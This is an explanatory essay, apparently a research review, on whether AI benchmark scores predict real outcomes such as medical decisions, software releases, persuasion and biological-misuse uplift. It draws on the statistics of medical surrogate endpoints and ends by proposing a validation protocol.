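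Given the full text of each case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate of roughly 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response. The models' 95% score on their own therefore did not come with a benefit to users on either outcome.

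In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

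Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, from which they picked 236 questions about the conditions in the ten cases. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several instances a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right.

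In the second test, another language model played the patient. It received the case, talked to the chatbot and answered the same questions as the human participants. These simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. They were also unnaturally consistent, choosing the right response in either all ten runs or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case. People were only slightly more likely to choose the right response in cases where simulated patients did well, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

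These comparisons show whether a case that is easy for a model is also easy for its users. Estimating a trial-level association would require many models, each with a benchmark score and a measured effect on users, and this study had three. When the models worked alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often, but GPT-4o's users named slightly more relevant conditions on average than Llama 3's users did. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often alone, and its users also named the fewest, but three models are too few to show whether that match was more than luck.

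A better benchmark could have predicted about half of the fall from 95% to 34%. Raman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the models' accuracy fell to 83% when the participants' own first messages replaced the doctors' text, and to 64% when whole conversations were used. A benchmark could include both changes. The remaining 30 points were lost after the model had answered, when people decided what to believe, and a test of the model alone does not include that step.

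The participants were paid £2.25 to judge invented illnesses, so people with real symptoms might take more care. A correct answer about an invented case is itself a surrogate for getting the right treatment. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

### Software developers' speed and output

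In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, which they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, believing it had made them roughly 20% faster.

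That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR believes the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Drug companies have a similar problem when they recruit for a confirmatory trial after the drug is on sale. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this method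 of measuring the gain is unreliable. The conclusion about speed is plausible, but it relies heavily on what developers told METR.

METR (2026) has since shown why such reports need care, in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people can use AI to do tasks that were hardly worth doing. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not be typical of technical workers.

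*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, instead of self-reports. It follows more than 100,000 developers and compares those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows output with all three as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

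| Stage of work | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A company that counted commits would report a 180% gain, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This is a low value, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. For illustration, take a single stage in which code X and human effort H have equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

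output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26, because human effort has not changed.

The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as a busy period began. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they found no difference in trend before adoption. They could not measure software quality directly and did not cover programs that companies write for their own use.

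Commits still predicted outcomes better than the MedQA scores did, because they at least predicted the right direction. Larger effects on code may also predict larger effects on releases. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while the agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. But two tools are too few to establish a relationship.

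### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Persuasion research has come much closer to medicine's trial-level analysis. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In each, some people had a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, while others had a neutral conversation. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

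The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. For each combination or strategy, the experiments measured the effect on people's support for the petition and the effect on signing, like a drug trial that measures both a surrogate and an endpoint. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

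By the standard formula, the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations run from about −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8. The first lies entirely below 0.70, so under IQWiG's rule attitude change would count as an invalid surrogate for signing. The second includes 0.70, so its result is unclear. The low correlations are weaker evidence against attitude change than they appear, because the strategies in the second experiment differed little in their effect on signing (16.2 to 23.7 points), which left little variation to predict. Random error in each estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero.

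Packing the conversation with facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective strategy for getting people to sign the petition. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A conversation could therefore get supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would have missed that effect.

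Changes in attitude were a better guide to who persuades best. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including world champion debaters. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted opinions on policy by 6.9 points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a separate experiment, people talked by text with an AI model or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. The AI model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

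Someone who had seen only the opinion results would have correctly predicted that AI would raise more money, but would have underestimated its lead, which was about twofold on opinions and threefold on donations. This is a single comparison, however, and the AI models had different instructions in the two experiments. For opinions they gave facts about the issue, while for donations the model explained what a gift would achieve, an approach that earlier work had found better at prompting action. The comparison therefore does not cleanly test whether a treatment's effect on attitudes predicts its effect on behaviour.

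In the same experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a strong surrogate for attitude change. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared. A developer could count claims without recruiting anyone. But in the petition experiments, information changed opinions without producing more signatures than other approaches did. The number of claims would therefore be a surrogate for attitude change, which is itself a surrogate for action and only weakly linked to it.

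An immediate effect can also overstate a lasting one. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud, where a victim needs to believe a story only for an afternoon, than for swinging an election, where opinions need to last until polling day.

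### Matching these cases to medicine's failures

The four ways that surrogates fail in medicine fit these cases loosely.

| Quick measure | Outcome | Did the measure predict it? | Closest failure in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's accuracy on its own | Users' judgement of medical cases | No | The treatment blocks one path of several |
| Commits | Software releases | Right direction, far too large | The treatment blocks one path of several |
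| Developers' own sense of their speed, 2025 | Time taken | Wrong direction | The treatment has an effect that the measure misses |
| Attitude change, comparing strategies | Petition signing | No | The treatment works by a path that bypasses the measure |
| Attitude change, comparing AI with canvassers | Donations | Yes, for who did better | None |

The petition result is the closest match to the interferon gamma case. Interferon gamma prevented infections without restoring the chemical that researchers had planned to measure, and conversations with AI led people to sign petitions without a corresponding change in their attitudes.

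The comparison with surrogate endpoints needs adjusting for the chatbots and the coding tools. A disease can do harm along parallel paths, but judging an illness or releasing software is a series of steps, none of which can be skipped. AI greatly improved one step, but people's limits at the next step cancelled most of the gain. Chatbot users also named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, possibly because the chatbot had the unmeasured side effect of replacing a good health website.

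The developers in METR's 2025 trial probably spent time writing instructions for the AI and checking its work, and overlooked that time when they judged their own speed. This explanation is a guess, as explanations in medicine often are.

Raman and colleagues summarise a study of health workers that gives an example of a surrogate off the causal path. The workers tested patients for conditions such as malaria, and a language model commented on their decisions. They reconsidered which tests to order, and the notes written with AI help got more favourable ratings. But the workers became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. The ratings may have depended on things like clear writing, which does not affect whether a patient has malaria.

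Sometimes a measure that worked in one place fails in another. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. It did well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts about 18% of patients. Drug regulators have the same worry when a company takes a surrogate from one disease and uses it for another.

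### Cyberattack

Computer break-ins happen constantly, unlike engineered outbreaks, so cyberattack looks like a promising field for checking a harm measure against the harm itself. Researchers would need exploit-writing scores for a series of models and a count of the successful attacks people carried out with each. It is unclear whether anyone has paired the two.

Computer break-ins that involve AI would be hard to count. A victim seldom learns whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. An AI developer can see what its users ask for but often can't see whether an attack worked. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws, so the total number of break-ins could fall even as the models' scores and the danger from any one attacker rise.

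There is some evidence about a related danger, the flaws in code that AI writes for honest users. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research on code-writing systems that scored well on benchmarks of whether their programs work, but nearly 40% of the programs contained security vulnerabilities. A benchmark that checks only whether a program works would miss these vulnerabilities, as a heart rhythm recording misses a drug's other effects. But a vulnerability is an intermediate outcome, and the figure does not show how many of them attackers ever used.

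## How could an AI harm measure be validated?

To validate a surrogate endpoint, researchers need many trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. Nobody appears to have such a collection for any measure of AI harm. The medical chatbot study compared three models, and the larger of the two petition experiments compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In October 2026 Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, worked out how to build and use such a collection for AI products. His outcomes are ones such as solved customer problems, but anyone validating a harm measure would face the same statistical difficulties and some extra ones.

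### Each change as a trial

Companies constantly change their AI products by rewriting the instructions, adjusting how the system looks up documents, or swapping in a newer model. Before adopting a change, a company can run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some of its users get the changed version and the rest keep the old one. It can also run an offline evaluation, in which both versions answer a fixed set of tasks and a grader scores the answers. The offline evaluation is quicker and cheaper, so companies would like to skip the A/B test whenever the offline result is clear.

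In Schultzberg's scheme, each change is a trial, the offline score is the surrogate, and user behavior in the A/B test is the endpoint. In his running example, a customer support assistant, the grader scores whether a reply solves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The endpoint is whether the problem stays solved for seven days, without a second contact or a hand-off to a human.

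He separates four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid.

| Level | The claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The automatic grader judges an answer as a person would | Agreement between the grader and human graders |
| Cross-system | The score ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores set against people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one trial, a change affects users' outcomes only through the score | Score and outcome for the same users |
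| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome | Many past changes, each with both effects |

The unit-level claim is Prentice's capture condition. Researchers usually can't check it for an offline evaluation because no user has both a score and an outcome. The grader scores answers to prepared tasks, while the A/B test follows real users. Most validation work addresses the output and cross-system levels, but a company that wants to skip an A/B test needs validation at the trial level.

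Schultzberg also proves that a surrogate can pass at the unit level and fail at the trial level, and that the reverse can happen. In one of his constructions, every change raises the score by one or two points, and within each change the outcome depends only on the score. But a point's effect on the outcome differs from one change to the next and is sometimes negative, and half the changes hurt users whether the score rises by one point or two.

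### Why a grader that agrees with people can still mislead

The grader in an offline evaluation is often another language model. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on both versions of the product, the measured difference between them will be 85% of the true difference (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) and in the same direction, so the grader's errors are a minor problem.

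Now suppose the grader recognises only 87% of the new version's correct answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The old version answers 63% of tasks correctly and the new one 65%. The grader passes 58.55% of the old version's answers (0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37) and 58.30% of the new version's (0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35). A real improvement of 2 points therefore appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding more tasks would not correct this error, and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

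In this example the grader agrees with a perfect human judge on about nine answers in ten for both versions, which most people would consider good. A company can detect the problem only by having people label answers from each version and comparing the grader's accuracy on the two. The same applies to harm measures that use AI graders. Yu and colleagues checked their AI grader against an expert on a small sample, so we can't tell from that check whether it was equally accurate for every chatbot.

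### How noise hides a good surrogate

A company that plots its past changes, with the effect on the score on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other, sees estimates and not the true effects. In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across changes (a standard deviation of 2 points). The offline evaluation measures each one with a standard error of 1 point, which adds a variance of 1, so 4/5 of the variation on that axis is real. The true effects on the outcome have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3, so on that axis only half is real. Schultzberg assumes a true trial-level R squared of 0.6. The company would see:

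0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Someone who took 0.24 at face value would reject a fairly good surrogate. The remedy is to subtract the known noise from the variances of the score and the outcome before computing R squared. This works because noise inflates each variance but doesn't change the covariance, as long as the errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated. The errors are related when a company computes both measures from the same user sessions, and in one of Schultzberg's simulations related errors made a true 0.6 look like 0.98.

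The corrected estimate is right or nearly right on average, but a single estimate can still be far from the true value. In simulations with 200 past changes, equal amounts of noise and signal, and a true value of 0.5, the typical error was about 0.17.

### When can a company skip the test?

Schultzberg then computes a surrogate threshold effect. The company first chooses a risk it will tolerate, say 10%, that a change it adopts without an A/B test does users no good or makes things worse. In the example the average change improves the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05, and the covariance between the two effects is 0.465. For a measured gain of x points, the predicted effect on the outcome is:

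0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (x − 0.5)

The 5 is the variance of the measured score effects, including noise. The true effect scatters around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. For the risk to be 10%, the prediction must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277, which corresponds to a gain of 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the company can drop any change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points, but it still needs to A/B test changes between these two thresholds.

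That leaves a lot in between. The company could adopt 14% of changes and drop 6% without testing, so an evaluation with an R squared of 0.6 saves one A/B test in five. With an R squared of 0.9 it would save about 43%, and with 0.3 only 3%. (For comparison, IQWiG's lower limit for a valid drug surrogate is equivalent to an R squared of 0.72, and 0.6 would fall in its unclear range.)

These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. If it has to estimate the relationship from its own records, it can get the threshold wrong. Schultzberg simulated companies that aimed for a 5% risk. With records of 100 past changes, one company in five chose a rule that exceeded that risk, and with 400 past changes, 6% did.

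### A test on 183 headlines

For a trial on real data, Schultzberg used the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions he had 183 tests, each with two headlines. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get without holding back the point to get them to click. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

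About 93% of the variation in the ratings and 74% of the variation in clicks was real rather than noise, but the ratings predicted clicks poorly, with a corrected R squared of 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could skip an A/B test only with a gain of 134 points on a scale that stops at 100, so every headline had to be tested.

Schultzberg deliberately had the model grade clarity, although the website counted clicks and a headline can win clicks by being vague. He wanted to show that precise measurement doesn't make a score a surrogate, and he accepts that a grader aimed at clicks might have done better. The exercise shows that his method can reject a poor surrogate, but it has not yet accepted a good one on real data.

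### Why a measure in use needs random audits

Once the company adopts every change with a gain above 2.94 points, it stops learning how those changes affect customers. It adds to its records only changes that scored between −3.02 and 2.94. If its engineers gradually learn to raise the grader's scores without helping anyone, the harm would fall mostly among the changes with the largest measured gains, which the company no longer tests.

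Schultzberg simulated this. Partway through, he made score gains above two points bring less and less benefit. The simulated company kept adopting about 19 of every 150 proposed changes per period, but 31% of those were harmful or useless, against the promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted without a test, detection rose to 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The selection has to be random because hand-picked changes don't represent the rest.

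The records can also be biased from the start. If the company has only A/B-tested changes that passed some informal check, the scores in its log cover a narrow range, and subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R squared of 0.6 then produces an estimate of exactly 1. Records of AI harm are likely to have this bias, because developers mostly release models that have passed their own safety tests.

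### Turning the method towards harm

Schultzberg's outcomes are product metrics, such as engagement, revenue and solved problems. A company in doubt can always run an A/B test on these, but it can't do that for an outcome like an epidemic.

The burden of proof also reverses, because a product team wants evidence that a change helps, whereas a safety team wants evidence that a new model adds no harm. If the numbers from the support example applied to a score that measures a dangerous ability and an outcome that measures harm, a developer could release a model without a full study only if it scored at least 3.02 points *lower* than its predecessor. New models usually score higher, so nearly every release would need the study. If the developer were willing to accept up to half a point of extra harm, models could gain about 2.4 points and still pass. If it also cut the tolerated risk from 10%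 to 1%, the allowed gain would drop to roughly zero. The benchmark's usefulness depends heavily on these two choices, which the developer can't settle by collecting more data.

For biological misuse, the best available endpoint is uplift in a laboratory. A validation study would need both a benchmark score and an uplift study for each of several models. The two studies from February 2026 together provide, at best, one such pair.

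Noise would be a serious problem. The laboratory trial's interval for its main result (0.24 to 2.62) corresponds to a standard error of about 0.61 on the logarithmic scale. If true uplift varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, a model one standard deviation above average would give 1.65 times the typical uplift. With trials of that size, only 40% of the variation in measured uplift would reflect true differences between models, and a benchmark with a true R squared of 0.9 would have a measured R squared of 0.36 or less. With 320 people per group, the measured R squared would be about 0.7.

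At the 2025 trial's cost per participant, a trial with two groups of 320 people would cost about $8 million. If the correlation is 0.95, meeting IQWiG's standard would take roughly fifteen such trials, each testing a different model, for a total of about $120 million. Testing all fifteen models in one trial with a single control group would cut that by nearly half. Any error in the control group's success rate would then shift every model's uplift by the same amount, which would change the intercept of the fitted line but not its slope.

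A cheaper option is to test an easier task. More than half of the novices grew human cells, so the trial measured AI's effect on that task nearly five times as precisely as its effect on completing all three tasks. But growing cells is further from an attack than completing all three, so researchers would gain precision by choosing an endpoint further from the harm.

The choice of models matters as much as the number. Schultzberg shows how two groups of changes, each with an R squared of zero, can produce an R squared of 0.81 when pooled, because one group is better than the other on both score and outcome. Pooling generations of AI models could easily have the same effect, since newer models score higher on benchmarks and probably help users more. A graph across generations would slope upwards even if benchmark scores didn't predict which of two models from the same year was more dangerous.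 Researchers would need several models from each generation so that they could also check the relationship within generations.

Even when R squared is estimated correctly, a surrogate can mislead about a minority of changes. In another simulation, one change in five followed a different and weaker relationship between surrogate and outcome. Schultzberg's method recovered the overall R squared almost exactly, but 26% of the changes adopted with it were harmful or useless, against a limit of 10%. Torcetrapib was an exception of this kind among drugs, and the equivalent among AI systems might be a model that helps people in a way earlier models couldn't.

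### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes an approach that needs fewer resources, which is to find "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine prevents disease. For example, flu researchers have long treated an antibody level of 1:40 on a standard blood test as the point at which people have about half the usual risk of infection.

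Researchers would run a few good uplift studies and record everything the participants ask the models. They would then identify where participants failed and where AI got them past a difficulty, and look for a benchmark question that tests the same thing. If one model led participants into a common mistake and another didn't, a good benchmark should score the two models differently on that point. If no suitable question exists, researchers can write one. SecureBio also asks whether the difference in overall uplift between two models matches the difference in their scores, which is the trial-level question. Once researchers have found correlates that pass, they can run them on every new model, before release if necessary, for a small fraction of what another study would cost.

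Rodriguez and colleagues took a first step toward validation by reanalyzing the 2025 trial. Many people in the AI group chose the wrong pieces of DNA, and that choice has a checkable answer. Evaluators could turn it into an automatic test, worded the way the novices worded it, and run it on each new model.

One difficulty, raised by a reader of SecureBio's post, is that one has to assume that bad advice caused the failure, that a newer model would have given better advice, and that the participant would then have succeeded. Each assumption is plausible, but the last can be far from certain. In Rodriguez and colleagues' figures, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Another difficulty is that matching failures to benchmark questions yields mostly individual-level evidence. It can establish that novices with good advice do better than novices with bad advice, much as patients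 with fewer extra heartbeats did better than other patients.

SecureBio itself lists further problems. Usefulness can jump suddenly once a model passes some level of reliability, as happened with coding agents, and a correlate fitted to models below that level would miss the jump. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, usually after a few generations, so researchers need to run the old and new benchmarks together for long enough to transfer the correlation. The benchmarks closest to real misuse are the ones that evaluators most need to keep secret, which limits how many outsiders can check them.

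### Writing down every assumption

Raman and colleagues propose a method that can start without a collection of trials. They ask benchmark designers to write down each assumption that links a score to the outcome it stands for, then test the assumptions one at a time. They distinguish task assumptions, about whether the test resembles real use, from outcome assumptions, about what people do afterwards and what follows from it. Researchers can check task assumptions from conversations alone, by comparing those in the benchmark with those of real users. Checking outcome assumptions takes data on people's behaviour, which a better benchmark can't replace.

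Designers would record the assumptions on a standard form, a "BenchmarkCard". The form covers who wrote the examples, whether each one contains all the information needed, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether the evaluation treats the model's answer as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. Anyone considering the model notes in a second column which assumptions hold in their setting. None of the five holds fully for the medical chatbot study. The next steps are to collect a small sample of real conversations, test the task assumptions, rank the outcome assumptions by how much they could matter, and run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones.

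Making an assumption true is sometimes easier than testing it. For example, Raman and colleagues suggest that a reminder system could get patients to follow the model's advice, which would make the quality of the advice a better guide to what patients do.

Nobody has yet filled in such a form for a biological benchmark, as far as published work shows. The form for a virology exam used as a surrogate for attacks by novices might look like this.

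| Assumption | Type | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices give the model the information that the exam questions contain | Task | Compare the questions with novices' messages from the 2025 trial |
| The model's advice is as good in a long conversation as in a single answer | Task | Have people hold such conversations with it, and grade the advice |
| Novices recognise good advice and follow it | Outcome | Compare the advice with their laboratory notebooks |
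| Novices with good advice can do the manual work | Outcome | A laboratory trial |
| Success with a harmless virus means success with a dangerous one | Outcome | No safe direct test |
| More capable people means more attacks | Outcome | No experiment |

The recorded conversations are less useful than they look for testing the long-conversation assumption. After the first message, the novices were responding to the old model's replies, so giving a new model the whole transcript doesn't reproduce the conversation they would have had with it.

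Raman and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the approach. They have worked through the numbers for only one study, and nobody has tested whether the forms change anyone's decisions. The share of a gap that each assumption explains also depends on the order in which researchers relax them. Checking every assumption on a list doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. A list drawn up for encainide in 1987 would have included "suppressing the beats prevents fibrillation" but probably not "the drug doesn't itself stop scarred hearts".

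### Risk models that start from benchmark scores

Several groups have gone further and put a number on every link. Most use some version of the same formula, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies to both cyberattacks and biological attacks:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and H is the harm from one successful attack. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a related score for biological weapons that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident.

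The most developed attempts to feed benchmark scores into this formula come from the research organisation SaferAI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of a single step, a criminal group's attempt to develop and install malware at a large company. The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They picked five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest exercise its AI model could solve.

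The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

If nothing else in the formula changed, going from 25% to 32.5% at this step would raise expected damage by 30%. But the estimates are multiplied together, so if four factors each rise by 30%, the total rises by a factor of about 2.9. If experts overestimate each factor a little, the errors multiply in the same way.

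In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues turned the pilot into a general six-step method. They choose scenarios, break each into factors, and estimate the risk without AI from historical cases. They then pick benchmarks relevant to each factor, ask experts what a given score implies for that factor, and combine the answers by simulation so that the total reflects the experts' uncertainty. They chose benchmarks over uplift studies for much the same reasons SecureBio gives, cost and speed.

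*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its estimates, the models of the time raised expected yearly damage above the level without AI for seven of the nine. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. On questions about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the humans. They were also more certain of their answers. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

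These models use expert opinion where a drug regulator would want trial-level evidence. Estimating what a benchmark score implies for an attacker's chance of success is like estimating what a fall in blood pressure implies for strokes, except that the blood pressure estimate is based on dozens of trials. Experts' record on such questions is not encouraging. The forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were making a similar judgement, and most expected AI to about double the success rate.

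In one check on its reviewers, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is reassuring about the figures for attacks without AI, for which historical cases exist, but it is little evidence that anyone can judge what a benchmark score implies.

A risk model can also have the wrong structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that simply multiplying the probabilities of each step understates the risk when attackers have alternatives. If an attacker can try two independent ways past an obstacle and each works 30% of the time, the attacker gets past it 51% of the time, but a model that includes only one of them would use 30%.

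The main advantage of a numerical model is that its predictions can be shown to be wrong. In SaferAI's example, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses then stay flat, the researchers know they have something to correct, whereas a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the risk could fit almost any result. For now, they have too little data on harm traceable to AI to run this check.

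### A validation protocol

The pieces above fit together into a single procedure. It takes a benchmark as a surrogate for uplift among a particular group of people.

1. **State the claim.** Name the benchmark, the people, the task, what the comparison group can use, and the kind of decision at stake. "Differences in this virology score predict differences in how many novices finish these laboratory tasks" is a testable claim, and "this benchmark measures biorisk" isn't.
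2. **List the assumptions and test the cheap ones first.** If novices' questions look nothing like the benchmark's, rewrite the benchmark before spending money on a trial.
3. **Choose about 15 models or more, several from each generation.** Study them at the same time, with people randomly assigned to one of the models or to a shared control group. Models whose weights are public are useful here, because no developer can withdraw or alter them.
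4. **Fix the scores in advance.** Decide how hard to push each model for its best answers, turn safeguards off in both the benchmark and the trial, and have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts for every model.
5. **Pick an outcome that a fair number of participants will reach.** Use different graders from those who scored the benchmark, and don't tell them who had which model.
6. **Estimate the relationship.** Subtract the noise, fit the line within generations as well as across them, and leave out each generation in turn to see whether the others predict it. If they do, a plot of actual against predicted uplift should have a slope near 1 and pass close to zero.
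7. **Set the rule.** Choose the largest uplift that society can tolerate and an acceptable chance of being wrong, then find the highest score at which the upper edge of the prediction band stays below that uplift. Any model above that score goes to a full uplift study.
8. **Audit at random.** Run the full study on a random share of the models that pass, and repeat the validation when a new generation arrives.

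Researchers could carry out this procedure now for medical advice. With the same group sizes and pay as in the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, testing sixteen models and a control group would take about 5,500 people and some £12,000 in payments, though staff and computing would cost more. If users' success rates differed between models with a standard deviation of five percentage points, roughly 85% of the measured variation would reflect real differences between the models. Participants would still be judging an invented illness, but the study would provide the first trial-level estimate of the association between an AI benchmark and something close to a harm.

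Parts of it are feasible for biology too. The 2025 transcripts and notebooks exist, so researchers can compare novices' messages with benchmark questions. Evaluators can give current models the novices' opening messages and grade the advice. Randomised studies of written and computer-based tasks, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, could cover many models without a laboratory if organisers recruited several hundred people instead of 57. The results would show whether benchmark scores predict uplift on such tasks. A benchmark that fails to predict it there is unlikely to do better for laboratory work.

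The laboratory version would take tens of millions of dollars, and developers would have to supply their closed models without the safety filters. Developers could begin the audits sooner by agreeing to let an outside body choose at random which of their releases get an uplift study. Each company has only a few major releases a year, so the sample would grow faster if they pooled it across the industry.

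## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

Medicine's methods for checking surrogates all depend on someone eventually measuring the outcomes themselves. A laboratory trial can measure whether AI assistance helps people finish experiments, but nobody can run a trial to measure whether it leads to epidemics. AI systems also differ from drugs because developers replace them every few months, they can behave differently during a test, and some users want to cause harm. Medicine has faced a version of each problem, though some of the parallels are loose.

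### Harms that nobody has observed

A sceptic can argue that a virology score is worse than a weakly supported surrogate for deaths in an attack, because no available evidence could support it. Evidence from 66 trials supported the kidney filtration slope, but no attack with an AI-assisted pathogen is known to have killed anyone, so a trial-level graph for biological misuse would have no deaths to plot against the scores.

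Drug regulators have the same difficulty with smallpox and nerve gas. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to either, and attacks are too rare to study. Since 2002 a regulation known as the Animal Rule has let the US regulator approve treatments for such exposures on animal evidence. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents it.
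- The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in one species that researchers have characterised well enough.
- The animal endpoint is clearly related to the benefit wanted in humans, which is usually survival.
- Data from animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

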